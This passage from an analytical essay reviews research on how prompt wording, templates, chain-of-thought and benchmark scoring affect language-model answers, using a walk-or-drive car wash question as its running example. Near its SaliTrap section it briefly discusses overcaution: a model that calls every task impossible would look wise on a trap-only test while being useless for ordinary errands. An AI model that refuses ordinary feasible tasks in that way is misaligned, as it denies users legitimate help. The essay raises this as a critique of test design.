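Scoring by probability can also fail in a less obvious way, when a template changes how the model begins its reply. Suppose the options are "A. Walk" and "B. Drive", and the program compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the model's next token. With one template, the model gives "B" 70% and "A" 20%. With another, the model is likely to reply in a full sentence, so it gives 95% to "The", as in "The best choice is B". It gives 2% to "A", which can also begin a sentence, and 1% to "B". The program then records "Walk", even though the model would have answered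 "Drive".

In Sclar and colleagues' data, the effect of layout depended on the scoring rule. A single small layout change moved accuracy by at least 5 percentage points in 24% of cases when a reply had to begin with the expected answer to count as correct, but in only 11% when the program ranked the options by probability.

In September 2025, Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts came from how answers were scored. They tested 7 models on 6 benchmarks with 12 templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template when a program compared the probabilities of the options. Hua and colleagues then let the model write its answers and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare them with the correct ones. Gemma-2 then averaged 90%, with a standard deviation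 across templates of half a percentage point.

Rankings also became steadier when a model judged the answers. Hua and colleagues compared the order of four open models under each pair of templates, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match. Switching to a model as judge raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenBookQA, which combines elementary science with everyday knowledge. The switch changed little on a mathematics benchmark, where their scoring program already recognized equivalent expressions.

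Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers under all 12 templates were either all right or all wrong. The figure was 80% on OpenBookQA, 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 86% on ARC-Challenge. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's result therefore changed with the template on seven of the 50 questions, even though its average accuracy was almost constant. They conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is reasonable for a benchmark average, but on OpenBookQA the template changed the result for one question in five, which could matter to someone asking only once.

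Sadrieh argues that ranking options by probability can also hide sensitivity to wording, because the right option only has to stay slightly ahead of the others and the method ignores what the model would write. Under this method, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank for all four models in the thesis. Sadrieh's main measure instead compares the words of a written answer with a reference, which can penalize a correct paraphrase. However, on a sample of questions from COPA, a test of causes and effects, the models always wrote one of the two options, so the changes there were real changes of answer.

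A paraphrase that changes a question's meaning can also make a model seem more sensitive to wording than it is. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) had models write nine versions of each of 11,469 factual questions. In one example, "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" became a question about the "geographical location" where they meet. The expected answer was still Khartoum, and the reply "Sudan's confluence" was counted as wrong. That reply is vague, but the reworded question no longer asked for a city.

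Sensitivity to wording could do harm in medical advice, but the evidence for it in Alkaeed (2026), *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, is weak. When the sentence structure of about 100 exam questions was changed, the share of valid responses from five older models fell from 98–99% to 93–95%. The paper's conclusion describes this as a drop in accuracy, but a valid response can still be medically wrong. The method for swapping words was also unreliable. In one example, it replaced "auscultation" (listening to sounds in the body) with "stethoscope".

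### What makes a model more or less sensitive

Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models using prompt templates that differed only in details such as capitalization and separators. Assistants were generally less sensitive to these changes than the base models they came from, and larger models were generally less sensitive than smaller ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity, with the first example usually making the most difference. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, were more sensitive than models that use all their weights for every token. Qin and colleagues suspect that a small change of layout can send the same question through different sub-networks.

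The difference between base models and assistants fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that post-trained models were more reliable across settings. It is also consistent with Sclar and colleagues' finding that sensitivity persisted in larger and post-trained models, since a factor can reduce sensitivity without eliminating it. Most of Qin's questions came from ARC and MMLU, which resemble school and professional exams, but the same factors also mattered in a further test on open-ended requests.

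Qin and colleagues measured sensitivity through interactions, the effects that words have only in combination. For two words, the calculation is

interaction = score with both − score with only the first − score with only the second + score with neither

Suppose the score for "drive" is 0 when "car" and "wash" are both masked, 0.1 when only "car" is visible, 0.2 when only "wash" is visible and 1.5 when both are visible. The interaction is 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.2, so most of the score depends on the words appearing together. Among the examined cases where a new template left the answer unchanged, 60–80% of the important interactions still reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

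They take this as a sign of hidden instability. But the method calculates interactions from the model's scores on questions with words masked, and people don't ask such questions. A model could answer complete questions reliably and still behave erratically on masked ones. The finding is better evidence that the same answer can depend on different combinations of words than that the answer is about to change.

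Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied 11 models with up to 4 billion weights, on tests that included CommonsenseQA. They began with the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt at a given layer. If two prompts have nearby hidden states, calculus gives an approximate limit on how far the log-probability of an answer can differ between them:

difference in log-probability ≤ length of gradient × distance between hidden states

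The gradient measures how quickly an answer's log-probability changes as the hidden state moves. If the gradient's length is 0.1 and the distance between the hidden states for the two wordings is 5, the log-probability can differ by at most about 0.5. An answer with a 40% probability under one wording would then have one between 24% and 66% under the other.

In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers, so the limit on how much the answers could differ was too loose to guarantee similar ones. But a loose limit doesn't cause answers to differ, and the approximation is least reliable when the hidden states are far apart. Liu and Chu's better evidence comes from an intervention in which forcing the hidden states of two prompts to match at one layer reduced sensitivity to wording.

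They also gave each model 500 questions per dataset in 12 templates, and calculated how much of the variation in the right answer's logit (the raw score that a model turns into a probability) came from the template and how much from the question. In nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for more. But a template can shift the logits of different answers together without changing their relative probabilities, so this result doesn't show that the template mattered more to the answer. If "drive" has a logit of 12 and "walk" has 10, "drive" is about 7.4 times as likely, and the same is true with logits of 7 and 5. A template could lower both logits by making the model more likely to begin with a full sentence, as in the scoring example above.

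Training can reduce a model's sensitivity to wording. Sadrieh trained a 1-billion-weight Llama model on several phrasings of the same examples together, and found that the phrasings pushed 57% of the weights in conflicting directions. One remedy kept only the pushes that agreed with the prevailing direction for each weight. This and a similar method nearly halved the variation per question in the two smaller models, on tasks they had not been trained on. The methods had no such advantage in the two larger models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights. Sensitivity therefore depends partly on the weights, even though it appears only when the prompt changes.

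The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and current ones may be less sensitive.

### Whether the wording supplies the knowledge

In Sclar and colleagues' example, both versions of the prompt had the same instructions and worked examples. The two colons contain no information about stereotypes, so they can't have taught the model how to sort the passages. The model must already have been able to do most of the task from its weights and the material the two prompts shared. The low score with colons shows only that the model didn't use that ability reliably.

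The same reasoning applies to the car wash question. If a new layout changed the model's answer from "walk" to "drive", and did the same for many similar errands, it would be hard to argue that the layout had supplied the missing fact. The Bayesian account would explain the change more easily, since wording can count as evidence even if a person sees no difference in meaning.

One success among several wordings is much weaker evidence that the model knows the answer. Trying ten wordings gives a guessing model ten chances to be right, just as repeated attempts do. Someone who already knows the answer could keep a wording that happened to work and claim it brought out the model's knowledge. Kambhampati's comparison with Clever Hans fits this case, because the person selected the right answer when the model couldn't. One way to check for this is to fix the wording in advance and use it on new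 questions.

Choosing a good wording is hard without knowing the answer. Razavi and colleagues tested several ways to predict whether a model would answer a given version of a question correctly. On questions from the TriviaQA dataset, the best method was right about 66% of the time. Asking a model whether it would get the question right predicted the result correctly only 47–52% of the time.

### Consistent answers without understanding

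Low sensitivity to wording doesn't prove good judgement either. A model that always recommends walking short distances will give the same wrong answer however someone phrases the car wash question. If the models that never chose "drive" in Wunderlich's test had also never chosen it across ten wordings, their output consistency would have been perfect.

Rewording is most likely to change an answer when the model is undecided. In the Bayesian account, a small cue in the wording hardly shifts a strong prior, so a model that is confidently wrong looks robust because its answer rarely changes. Sadrieh's main measure therefore leaves out questions that a model gets wrong under every wording.

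Sensitivity and accuracy do tend to go together. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, changed words in the question itself and used this formula:

sensitivity = 1 − (number of answers that match the most common answer / total number of answers)

If a model answers "walk" to seven of ten versions of a question, its sensitivity is 0.3. Across the combinations of model and prompt tested, the correlation between sensitivity and accuracy was −0.88, so the more consistent combinations were usually more accurate. Some alterations may have changed a question's meaning, in which case a different answer could be correct.

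Lu and colleagues' CommonsenseQA results include clear exceptions. When they added background knowledge to the prompt, GPT-3.5's sensitivity fell from 0.31 to 0.20, but its accuracy also fell, from 80% to 75%. A small Flan-T5 model was fairly consistent but usually wrong with the original prompt. With the added knowledge, its accuracy rose from 26% to 76%, and its sensitivity rose from 0.23 to 0.31.

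In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) did the reverse, changing the instruction's meaning to see whether performance suffered. The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In a good template, they asked whether we are "justified in saying that" the second sentence is true. In a misleading one, they asked whether the text was sports news, and in an irrelevant one, they inserted a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long.

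Given a few examples of the task, models did about as well with irrelevant templates as with good ones. This held even for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Results with misleading templates were mixed, and each model did worse with at least one type. However, every model except GPT-3 was retrained on the examples, so it could have learned the task from them regardless of the template.

T0 provides a cleaner comparison. Its developers had post-trained it on hundreds of prompts, and it could attempt the task without examples. The version with 3 billion weights did about as well with misleading instructions as with good ones. T0++, post-trained on more datasets, did better with good instructions than with any type of bad one, although Webson and Pavlick thought it still scored too well with the bad ones. Results on Winograd sentences followed the same general pattern as those on the main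 task.

A person asked whether a passage is sports news would answer that question, and would score badly on the task the researchers had in mind. The models may have scored well because two sentences followed by a yes-or-no question resembled a familiar task, much as worked examples with random labels still helped models recognize what to do. Ignoring the instruction happened to produce the right answer here, but it would be a fault in a model that answers "drive" to every version of the car wash question, because that model would also tell someone to drive 50 meters to buy a gift card.

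## Experiments that add reasoning steps, hints or facts to a prompt

People who want a better answer from a model often add an instruction to reason, a warning or some background to the prompt. If the answer improves, how much credit the addition deserves depends on what they had to know to write it.

| Added to the car wash question | What its author had to know |
|---|---|
| "Before you answer, state the goal." | Nothing about this question |
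| "Careful, this question has a catch." | That the obvious answer is wrong |
| "The car has to be at the car wash." | The fact that decides the answer |

The instruction to state the goal is a procedure that contains no facts about cars. If it changes the answer from "walk" to "drive", the missing fact must have come from the model's weights, which is clean evidence of elicitation. The warning is a hint that leaves the model to find the problem, but with only two options, a model that merely abandons its first choice will also answer "drive". If the prompt states the fact itself, the experiment tests only whether the model can draw the conclusion. Kambhampati's comparison with Clever Hans applies to both the hint and the fact, because whoever wrote them already knew why "walk" was wrong.

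Many prompts mix these. Worked examples, for instance, demonstrate a procedure but may also give away what sort of trick to expect.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested a prompt containing eight arithmetic problems, with a few sentences of reasoning between each question and its answer. A model that read these examples before a new problem wrote out similar reasoning before its answer. The largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored more than twice as high on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, as they did with examples that had only answers. Models with well under 100 billion weights did not benefit. They wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, which could lower their scores.

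Two control experiments tested why the reasoning helped. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra tokens to compute with but no reasoning. In the other, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, so the reasoning could help only if seeing it in the prompt's examples drew out relevant knowledge. Neither did much better than prompting with ordinary examples, so in arithmetic, at least, the model seems to have used the steps it wrote.

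The results on common sense were mixed. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require an unstated step. For example, whether a pear would sink in water depends on the pear's density. With chain-of-thought examples, the largest PaLM model scored 75.6% on StrategyQA, above the previous best of 69.4%. The gain on CommonsenseQA was minimal.

Later in 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with a single phrase, "Let's think step by step". Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) measured its effect on GPT-4-Turbo in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*. One task was to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone. The phrase raised accuracy from 56% to 96% on this task, and from 10% to 53% on joining the last letters of a list of words. The phrase doesn't explain how to track a coin, so the model must already have been able to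 do it. The content of worked examples again mattered little on the coin task. The model scored 97% when their reasoning was incorrect and 99% when it was correct.

### Reasoning and facts that come from the model

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, used a plain question as the prompt, without adding even a short phrase, and changed how the model's answer began. A model normally starts its answer with the most likely first token. Wang and Zhou made PaLM-2 start an answer with each of its ten most likely first tokens and continue as usual from there.

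Asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, the model's usual answer was "odd". One of the alternative answers began with "1964" and went on to "an even year". To choose among the ten without knowing the right answer, Wang and Zhou measured the model's confidence:

confidence = probability of the top token − probability of the runner-up, averaged over the tokens of the final answer

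The direct answer about Cage had a confidence of 0.12, and the answer that began with the year had 0.95. On 100 questions like this, choosing the most confident answer raised accuracy from 57%, not far above guessing, to 95%. On GSM8K, the same method raised the score of the largest PaLM-2 base model from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% its post-trained version scored.

This is about the clearest evidence of elicitation possible, since nobody supplied a procedure, a hint or a fact. The Cage question resembles the car wash question in that the model had both pieces of knowledge it needed (the birth year and which numbers are even) but usually answered before combining them. However, a question about someone's birth year makes it obvious which fact to look up, unlike the car wash question.

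Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, had one model write relevant facts before another answered the question. They gave GPT-3 five examples of questions paired with useful background statements, then had it write up to 20 statements for each new question. A smaller model, T5, answered the question once with each statement and once with none, and they used its most confident answer. For a sentence about how many shells clams have, T5 preferred "no" without a statement but chose "two" when given "Clams have a bivalve shell".

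Adding statements to the prompt raised T5's score on CommonsenseQA from 39.9% to 47.3%. Adding random sentences from GPT-3 instead lowered it to 21.8%, so the content of the statements mattered. But a version of T5 already trained to answer such questions improved only from 85.2% to 85.3% with the statements, and random sentences did just as well.

When GPT-3 writes the facts in T5's prompt, it adds knowledge that T5 may lack. A better test of elicitation is whether GPT-3 benefits from its own statements, and these improved its performance by 9.0% on a test about the numbers of everyday things. The statements can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues had two experts check statements that had changed whether T5 answered correctly. The experts judged 83% of them factually correct, 72% helpful and 13% harmful.

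### Where the gains stop

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that written reasoning helps mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic, although by 2024 many researchers assumed it would help with almost any problem that called for thought. Across 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without it.

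Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. There was little or no difference on CommonsenseQA, PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande. On MMLU, a broad exam, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. The 2026 survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* still cites these results as evidence that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

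Sprague and colleagues also separated planning from carrying out the plan. They had models write a plan for a mathematics problem as a short program, then solve the problem either immediately or with written steps. On many tests, most of the gain came from writing out the steps while carrying out the plan, and little came from having the plan. Running the program on a computer worked better still.

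The hard part of the car wash question is noticing that the plan must include the car, since carrying out the plan is trivial. If chain-of-thought helps mainly with execution, a general instruction to think step by step should help little with hidden constraints. StrategyQA raises some doubt about this, because its questions also depend on unstated facts and 10 of the 14 models improved on it by a statistically significant amount. However, its questions are designed to be broken into steps, and a reader can usually tell that they need some thought.

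Stechly and colleagues tested whether worked examples teach a model a method it can apply to new cases. They used an easy version of Blocks World in which every block starts on the table and the goal is one stack. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the stated order.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 4% | 10% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5% | 10% |
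| Explanation of planning in general, with an example | 7% | 5% |
| Examples of a method for any Blocks World problem | 51% | 37% |
| Examples of a method for single stacks only | 59% | 25% |

Their table only partly supports their conclusion that examples help only when they fit the problem very closely. The method for any Blocks World problem helped both models a great deal, and Claude did better with it than with the more specific method. But accuracy dropped sharply as the stacks grew taller than the ones in the examples, although the method stayed the same. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports a similar weakness on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Models given worked examples copied the style of the examples but often missed the solution.

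These results support Kambhampati's view better than the coin task does. In Blocks World, the general phrase added at most two points for any model, and nearly all the improvement came from examples whose author had worked out a method, whereas on the coin task the phrase produced almost all the improvement. Wang and Zhou draw a similar distinction. They think prompts mostly bring out reasoning a model already has, but that worked examples play a "teaching" role on complex artificial tasks.

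### Models that reason by default

All of this work assumed that a model would answer immediately unless told to reason. Post-training has since led many models to write out reasoning even when the prompt contains only a question.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts on GSM8K. Mathstral, a 7-billion-weight model trained for mathematical reasoning, scored 83.8% when given only the problem and 86.1% when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". Its best score with worked examples from the dataset was 74.2%. The phrase helped Llama-3.1-8B, a general assistant, much more, raising its score from 67.3% to 81.4%.

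Pushkin and colleagues blame the lower scores on distraction, because a model that imitates someone else's examples also has to adopt their style and format. When the examples were Mathstral's own correct solutions, its score recovered to as much as 85.5%. Some apparent losses came only from how answers were scored. After one worked example, a Qwen model scored 3.0% when a program looked for answers in the dataset's format, but 86.9% when the researchers had it restate its final answer as a number.

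Newer models respond differently to changes in the prompt. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) tested seven open reasoning models on science, mathematics and truthfulness questions. The best, a Gemma 4 model, averaged 77.6% with a bare prompt, 72.4% with a chain-of-thought prompt and 69.9% when worked examples were added. But a smaller Gemma 4 model did slightly better with worked examples. The study did not test everyday judgement, and it limited answers to between 256 and 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning short.

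When a model reasons without being told to, a bare prompt and a "step by step" prompt both produce reasoning, so a small gain from the second is now weak evidence about whether reasoning helps. A prompt can still change what the model reasons about, which matters because a model could write three paragraphs on the fuel cost of a 50-meter drive without considering the purpose of the trip.

### Jo's car wash experiment

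Jo had built InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. In a routine test, it answered "drive" to the car wash question, while all the models Jo tried without the program answered "walk". InterviewMate's system prompt had several parts, and Jo wanted to know which one caused the difference.

In February 2026, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of six system prompts, using a distance of 100 meters instead of 50. One part of the prompt gave the model the role of an expert advisor. Another specified that the user, Sarah, was at home and that her 2022 Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. A third part was STAR, a standard framework for preparing interview answers, which made the model write out the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order. The full version also had background of the kind that InterviewMate retrieves from its records,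 including that the car needed washing after a road trip.

| System prompt | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| All of these and retrieved background | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The role made the model take about 60% longer to respond but changed none of its answers, so a longer answer was not enough to improve them. The facts about the user included the car's location, which the question leaves out, but the model still usually recommended walking. STAR added no facts and did far better (17 versus 6). If the two prompts were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one in a thousand such experiments.

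Jo's explanation centers on the "Task" line, where the model has to write down the goal before it recommends anything. Every later word depends partly on that line, so if the model has just written that the car must get to the car wash, "drive" is the natural way to continue. The line was mainly about the car in all 17 correct answers, as in "Get your car to the car wash", and about the person in the three wrong ones.

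That is plausible, but the match between the line and the answer doesn't prove that one caused the other. The model may already have been more likely to answer "drive" or "walk" when it wrote the line, in which case that tendency would explain both. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) also points out that each word of an answer depends on the question as well as the reasoning, so a model can answer straight from the question without using what it has written. Jo saw an example of this in about 10% of the wrong answers, where the model wrote that the car had to be there but still recommended walking.

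Two further experiments could test whether the model needs the written goal. In one, a researcher would write the "Task" line for the model, sometimes about the car and sometimes about the person, and check whether the answer changed to match. In the other, the model would give its recommendation first and fill in the four headings afterward, as in Wei and colleagues' control. If it still chose "drive" 85% of the time, the written goal would not be needed, and STAR would be working as a cue to answer more carefully.

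Jo also credits 85 points to STAR, 10 to the facts about the user and 5 to the retrieved background. This split depends on the order in which Jo added these parts to the prompt, as in the invented example of an old and a new model. The facts about the user added 30 points without STAR and 10 with it. The smallest differences are also very uncertain, since 10 points is two answers out of 20 and 5 points is one. Even a perfect score on 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate of about 84%.

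The same caution applies to what Jo calls the recovery paradox. After a wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking. Without STAR, the model corrected itself 95% to 100% of the time. With STAR, it corrected itself in two cases out of three, and with STAR and the facts about the user, it failed to correct itself in the only case. Jo suggests that a model is less likely to correct a wrong answer after writing a structured argument for it. That may be right, but the results with STAR come from only four wrong answers.

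STAR comes close to the kind of prompt that would count against Kambhampati's account, because it was designed for job interviews by people who had never heard of the car wash question. But Jo chose to study it because it had already worked on this question, and tested it on only one model and one problem, so it could have failed on other errands. Jo followed up the experiment in March 2026.

### SaliTrap

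Wu and colleagues tested many more problems with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 questions from July 2026 that covers four kinds of impossibility. In some questions, a tool lacks a property that the task needs, like the slotted spoon for carrying water. In others, the setting stops a tool from working, as a strong magnetic field does with a compass. In a third kind, time or biology makes a plan impossible, such as studying tomorrow to raise the mark on an exam already graded. In the rest, someone breaks a rule, for example by paying at a supermarket with amusement park tokens.

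Each question includes about six numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel, at most 8 kilograms at a time. The user asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. The right response is that the sand would run out of the funnel.

The best of the 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight did so less than 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues wanted questions that models would fail, so they tested each draft on four models and had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite those that proved too easy. The four models used for testing drafts were also among the 12, so the scores are not a fair ranking. One of the four, DeepSeek-R1, avoided only 23.8% of the traps even though it reasons at length.

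The scoring was also strict. To count as avoiding the trap, a model had to notice the problem early and decline the task. A response that began calculating trips before realizing the funnel was useless counted as a failure, even if it ended with the right advice.

### Asking the models again

To test their claim that the models had the knowledge but failed to use it, Wu and colleagues took cases in which four of the models had noticed the impossibility but carried out the task anyway, and tried three new prompts. In one, they warned the model that the task might have an impossible premise and told it to say whether the task was feasible. In another, they said the question was a deliberate trap and told the model to find the impossible premise and not do the task. In the last, they left out the task, stated only the impossible premise in one sentence, and asked whether it was realistic and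 why.

| Share of these cases corrected | Warning | Told it is a trap | Statement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% |

The recovery rates above 90% come from cases where the models' output had already mentioned the problem. The new prompts mainly changed whether the models acted on it, so the rates are weaker support than they appear.

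The two prompts with rates above 90% for all four models also contained strong hints. Telling a model that a question contains an impossible premise reveals much of the answer. Presenting the statement alone reveals even more, since it may be a sentence such as "a slotted spoon cannot hold liquid water". A model that agreed with everything would do well on this prompt, and mixing in false statements would have revealed whether a model was doing so. Repeating the original questions unchanged would have helped show whether some answers improved by chance.

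Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 55.5% of its answers, but the re-asked cases made up only 13.2% of all its answers, so the test covers about a quarter of its failures. It covers about 60% of GLM-5.1's failures.

In the remaining failures, the model noticed the problem late or not at all. Wu and colleagues count 29% to 60% of answers as never raising the problem, but this must include answers that raised it late, because their figures would otherwise add up to more than 100%. Subtracting the late answers leaves roughly 19% to 48% in which the model never mentioned the problem. These are the cases where the model might lack the knowledge, and re-asking did not cover them.

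### Three prompts for every question

A second experiment provides better evidence. Wu and colleagues tested GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, putting one of three instructions before every question in the set.

| Instruction | GLM-5.1 avoids the trap | DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoids the trap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Check that the tools, materials and conditions suit the task, and stop if they don't | 57.4% | 42.5% |
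| Judge feasibility in one sentence, then explain and stop, or continue | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| Warning that the question may hide an impossible premise | 47.8% | 34.7% |

None of the instructions mentions funnels or compasses, so the facts had to come from the models. These prompts also covered the cases that re-asking had left out. With the instruction to check tools, materials and conditions, the share of answers that identified the problem late or never fell from 43.0% to 5.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 27.1% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1. In many of those cases, the model evidently had the knowledge but had not used it.

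These instructions do more than give the model a procedure, though. The warning is a hint. Checking tools and conditions is a sensible habit, but the instruction to do so also points the model to where most of these traps are. The first two instructions also tell the model to stop if the task is impossible, which changes what the user is asking for. Without that instruction, a model that notes that a funnel can't hold sand and then calculates the number of trips may be doing what the user asked, so some of the improvement may come from permission to refuse.

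Even with the best instruction, GLM-5.1 failed on more than two-fifths of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on more than half. In nearly all of its remaining failures, GLM-5.1 either identified the problem but carried on, or refused without giving the right reason. The instruction with the most rigid steps helped least. Wu and colleagues suspect that models wrote the required sentence about feasibility as a formality and then ignored it. STAR is also rigid but worked well for Jo, so rigidity alone does not seem to determine whether an instruction helps.

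Every question in SaliTrap has a trap, so a model that called every task impossible and gave a plausible reason would appear cautious and wise on this test, even though it would be useless for ordinary errands. Jo's experiment has the same problem, because a prompt that made the model answer "drive" to everything would have scored 100%. Neither study included matched questions in which the obvious answer is right, such as whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card.

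## Paired questions that test whether a right answer reflects judgement

Li and colleagues built *The Model Says Walk* around the kind of matched questions missing from the papers by Jo and by Wu and colleagues. A model that says "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash should switch to "walk" when the errand is to buy a gift card there. A model with a fixed preference for driving will still say "drive".

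Another way to check a right answer is to read the model's explanation, but the explanation often doesn't match the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the follow-up to Jo's car wash experiment, used a program to search each answer for a statement that the car had to be at the car wash. With one long system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "drive" in 6 of 20 trials and stated the constraint in 7, but did both in only 2. Four of the six right answers therefore didn't give the reason driving is right, and five answers gave the reason without recommending driving. The program looked for fixed patterns of words, so it may have missed some statements of the constraint.

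### Measuring selectivity

Each pair offers the same two actions. The constrained action, such as driving, is right when the hidden constraint applies. The other action, such as walking, is right when a changed fact removes the constraint. A tester puts both versions to the model several times and calculates

p_A = share of answers that choose the constrained action when the constraint applies

p_R = share of answers that choose the constrained action when the constraint is removed

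selectivity S = p_A − p_R

balanced accuracy = (1 + S) / 2

Selectivity is 1 for a model that always changes its answer correctly and 0 for a model that ignores the constraint. Balanced accuracy is the model's average score on the two versions.

A model that always answers "drive" has a p_A of 1 and a p_R of 1. It scores 100% on a test that contains only constrained questions, but its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 is a less extreme case. On the pairs Li and colleagues wrote, its p_A was 1.00 and its p_R was 0.18, which gives a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 91%. It ranked first of ten models by accuracy on the constrained questions and fourth by the paired score.

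Plain accuracy overstates the paired score by half the difference between two error rates:

p_A − balanced accuracy = ½ × [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

The term p_R is how often the model applies a constraint that isn't there, and 1 − p_A is how often it misses one that is there. For Claude Opus 4.6, the overstatement is 9 percentage points, half of 0.18.

The same arithmetic applies to prompts. Suppose an instruction to be careful raises p_A from 0.60 to 0.90 and p_R from 0.20 to 0.50. A test with only constrained questions would show a gain of 30 points, but selectivity would stay at 0.40. The instruction would have made the model more likely to answer "drive" but no better at telling when that answer is right.

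### Varying the distance

Li and colleagues first examined the car wash question in seven open models, five from the Qwen family and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Open models let a researcher read off the probability of each possible next word. They added "Final:" after the question and calculated

score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A score above zero indicates a preference for walking. The score was measured at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, first for the original question and then for one about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

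The distance is irrelevant to someone who realizes that the car has to be at the car wash. A model that reasoned this way would score below zero at every distance, and a graph of its scores would be roughly flat. If the model instead weighed the need for the car against the distance, its car wash curve would have the same shape as its coffee curve but lie lower.

The results looked much more like the second pattern. The car wash and coffee curves correlated at 0.80 to 0.97, and the car wash curve was lower in every model. At 100 meters, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the car wash question. Their car wash curves crossed into "drive" at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

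| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance with "drive" for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

At 10 meters, Qwen3-32B gave odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favor of walking for coffee and 130 to 1 for the car wash. The need for the car cut the odds by a factor of more than 30, a large effect but far too small to change the answer. In the invented Bayesian example, a goal statement that was decisive with even priors likewise had little effect against a strong prior.

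GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that chose "drive" in every phrasing. Its score still fell with distance, so distance influenced its choice too. It got the question right because it only slightly favored walking to begin with, even for a coffee 10 meters away, and a modest push toward driving was enough to reverse that preference.

Li and colleagues describe the constraint as shifting the curve by a roughly constant amount, which fits some models better than others. Two curves can be highly correlated even when one is flatter. When the errand was filling the tank at a gas station, Qwen3-8B's score at 10 meters was 12.3 lower than for coffee, while the average difference across all distances was only 5.3. The constraint therefore flattened that model's curve considerably, though not completely. The coffee question doesn't mention a car, so part of the difference may come from the mention of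 a car rather than the need to bring it.

The method also measures the answer before the model has written anything. That answer may differ from the advice the same model would give after a few sentences of reasoning.

Price had a similar influence to distance. In another set of questions, the researchers varied the price at a cheap shop that couldn't provide the service the user needed. The scores again followed the price whether or not the constraint applied. But the constraint had a larger effect here, and five of the six models tested chose the right option at every price. A model can therefore answer reliably in one kind of situation while still treating the constraint as one factor to weigh.

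### Which constraints models miss

To find out how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday decisions. Of these, 142 have a hidden constraint and 141 are rewrites without it. The rest include versions with stronger or weaker cues. The researchers gave each prompt ten times to each of 14 models and had another model, Qwen3-32B, grade the answers.

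On the 142 prompts with a constraint, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. The errors were concentrated in one category.

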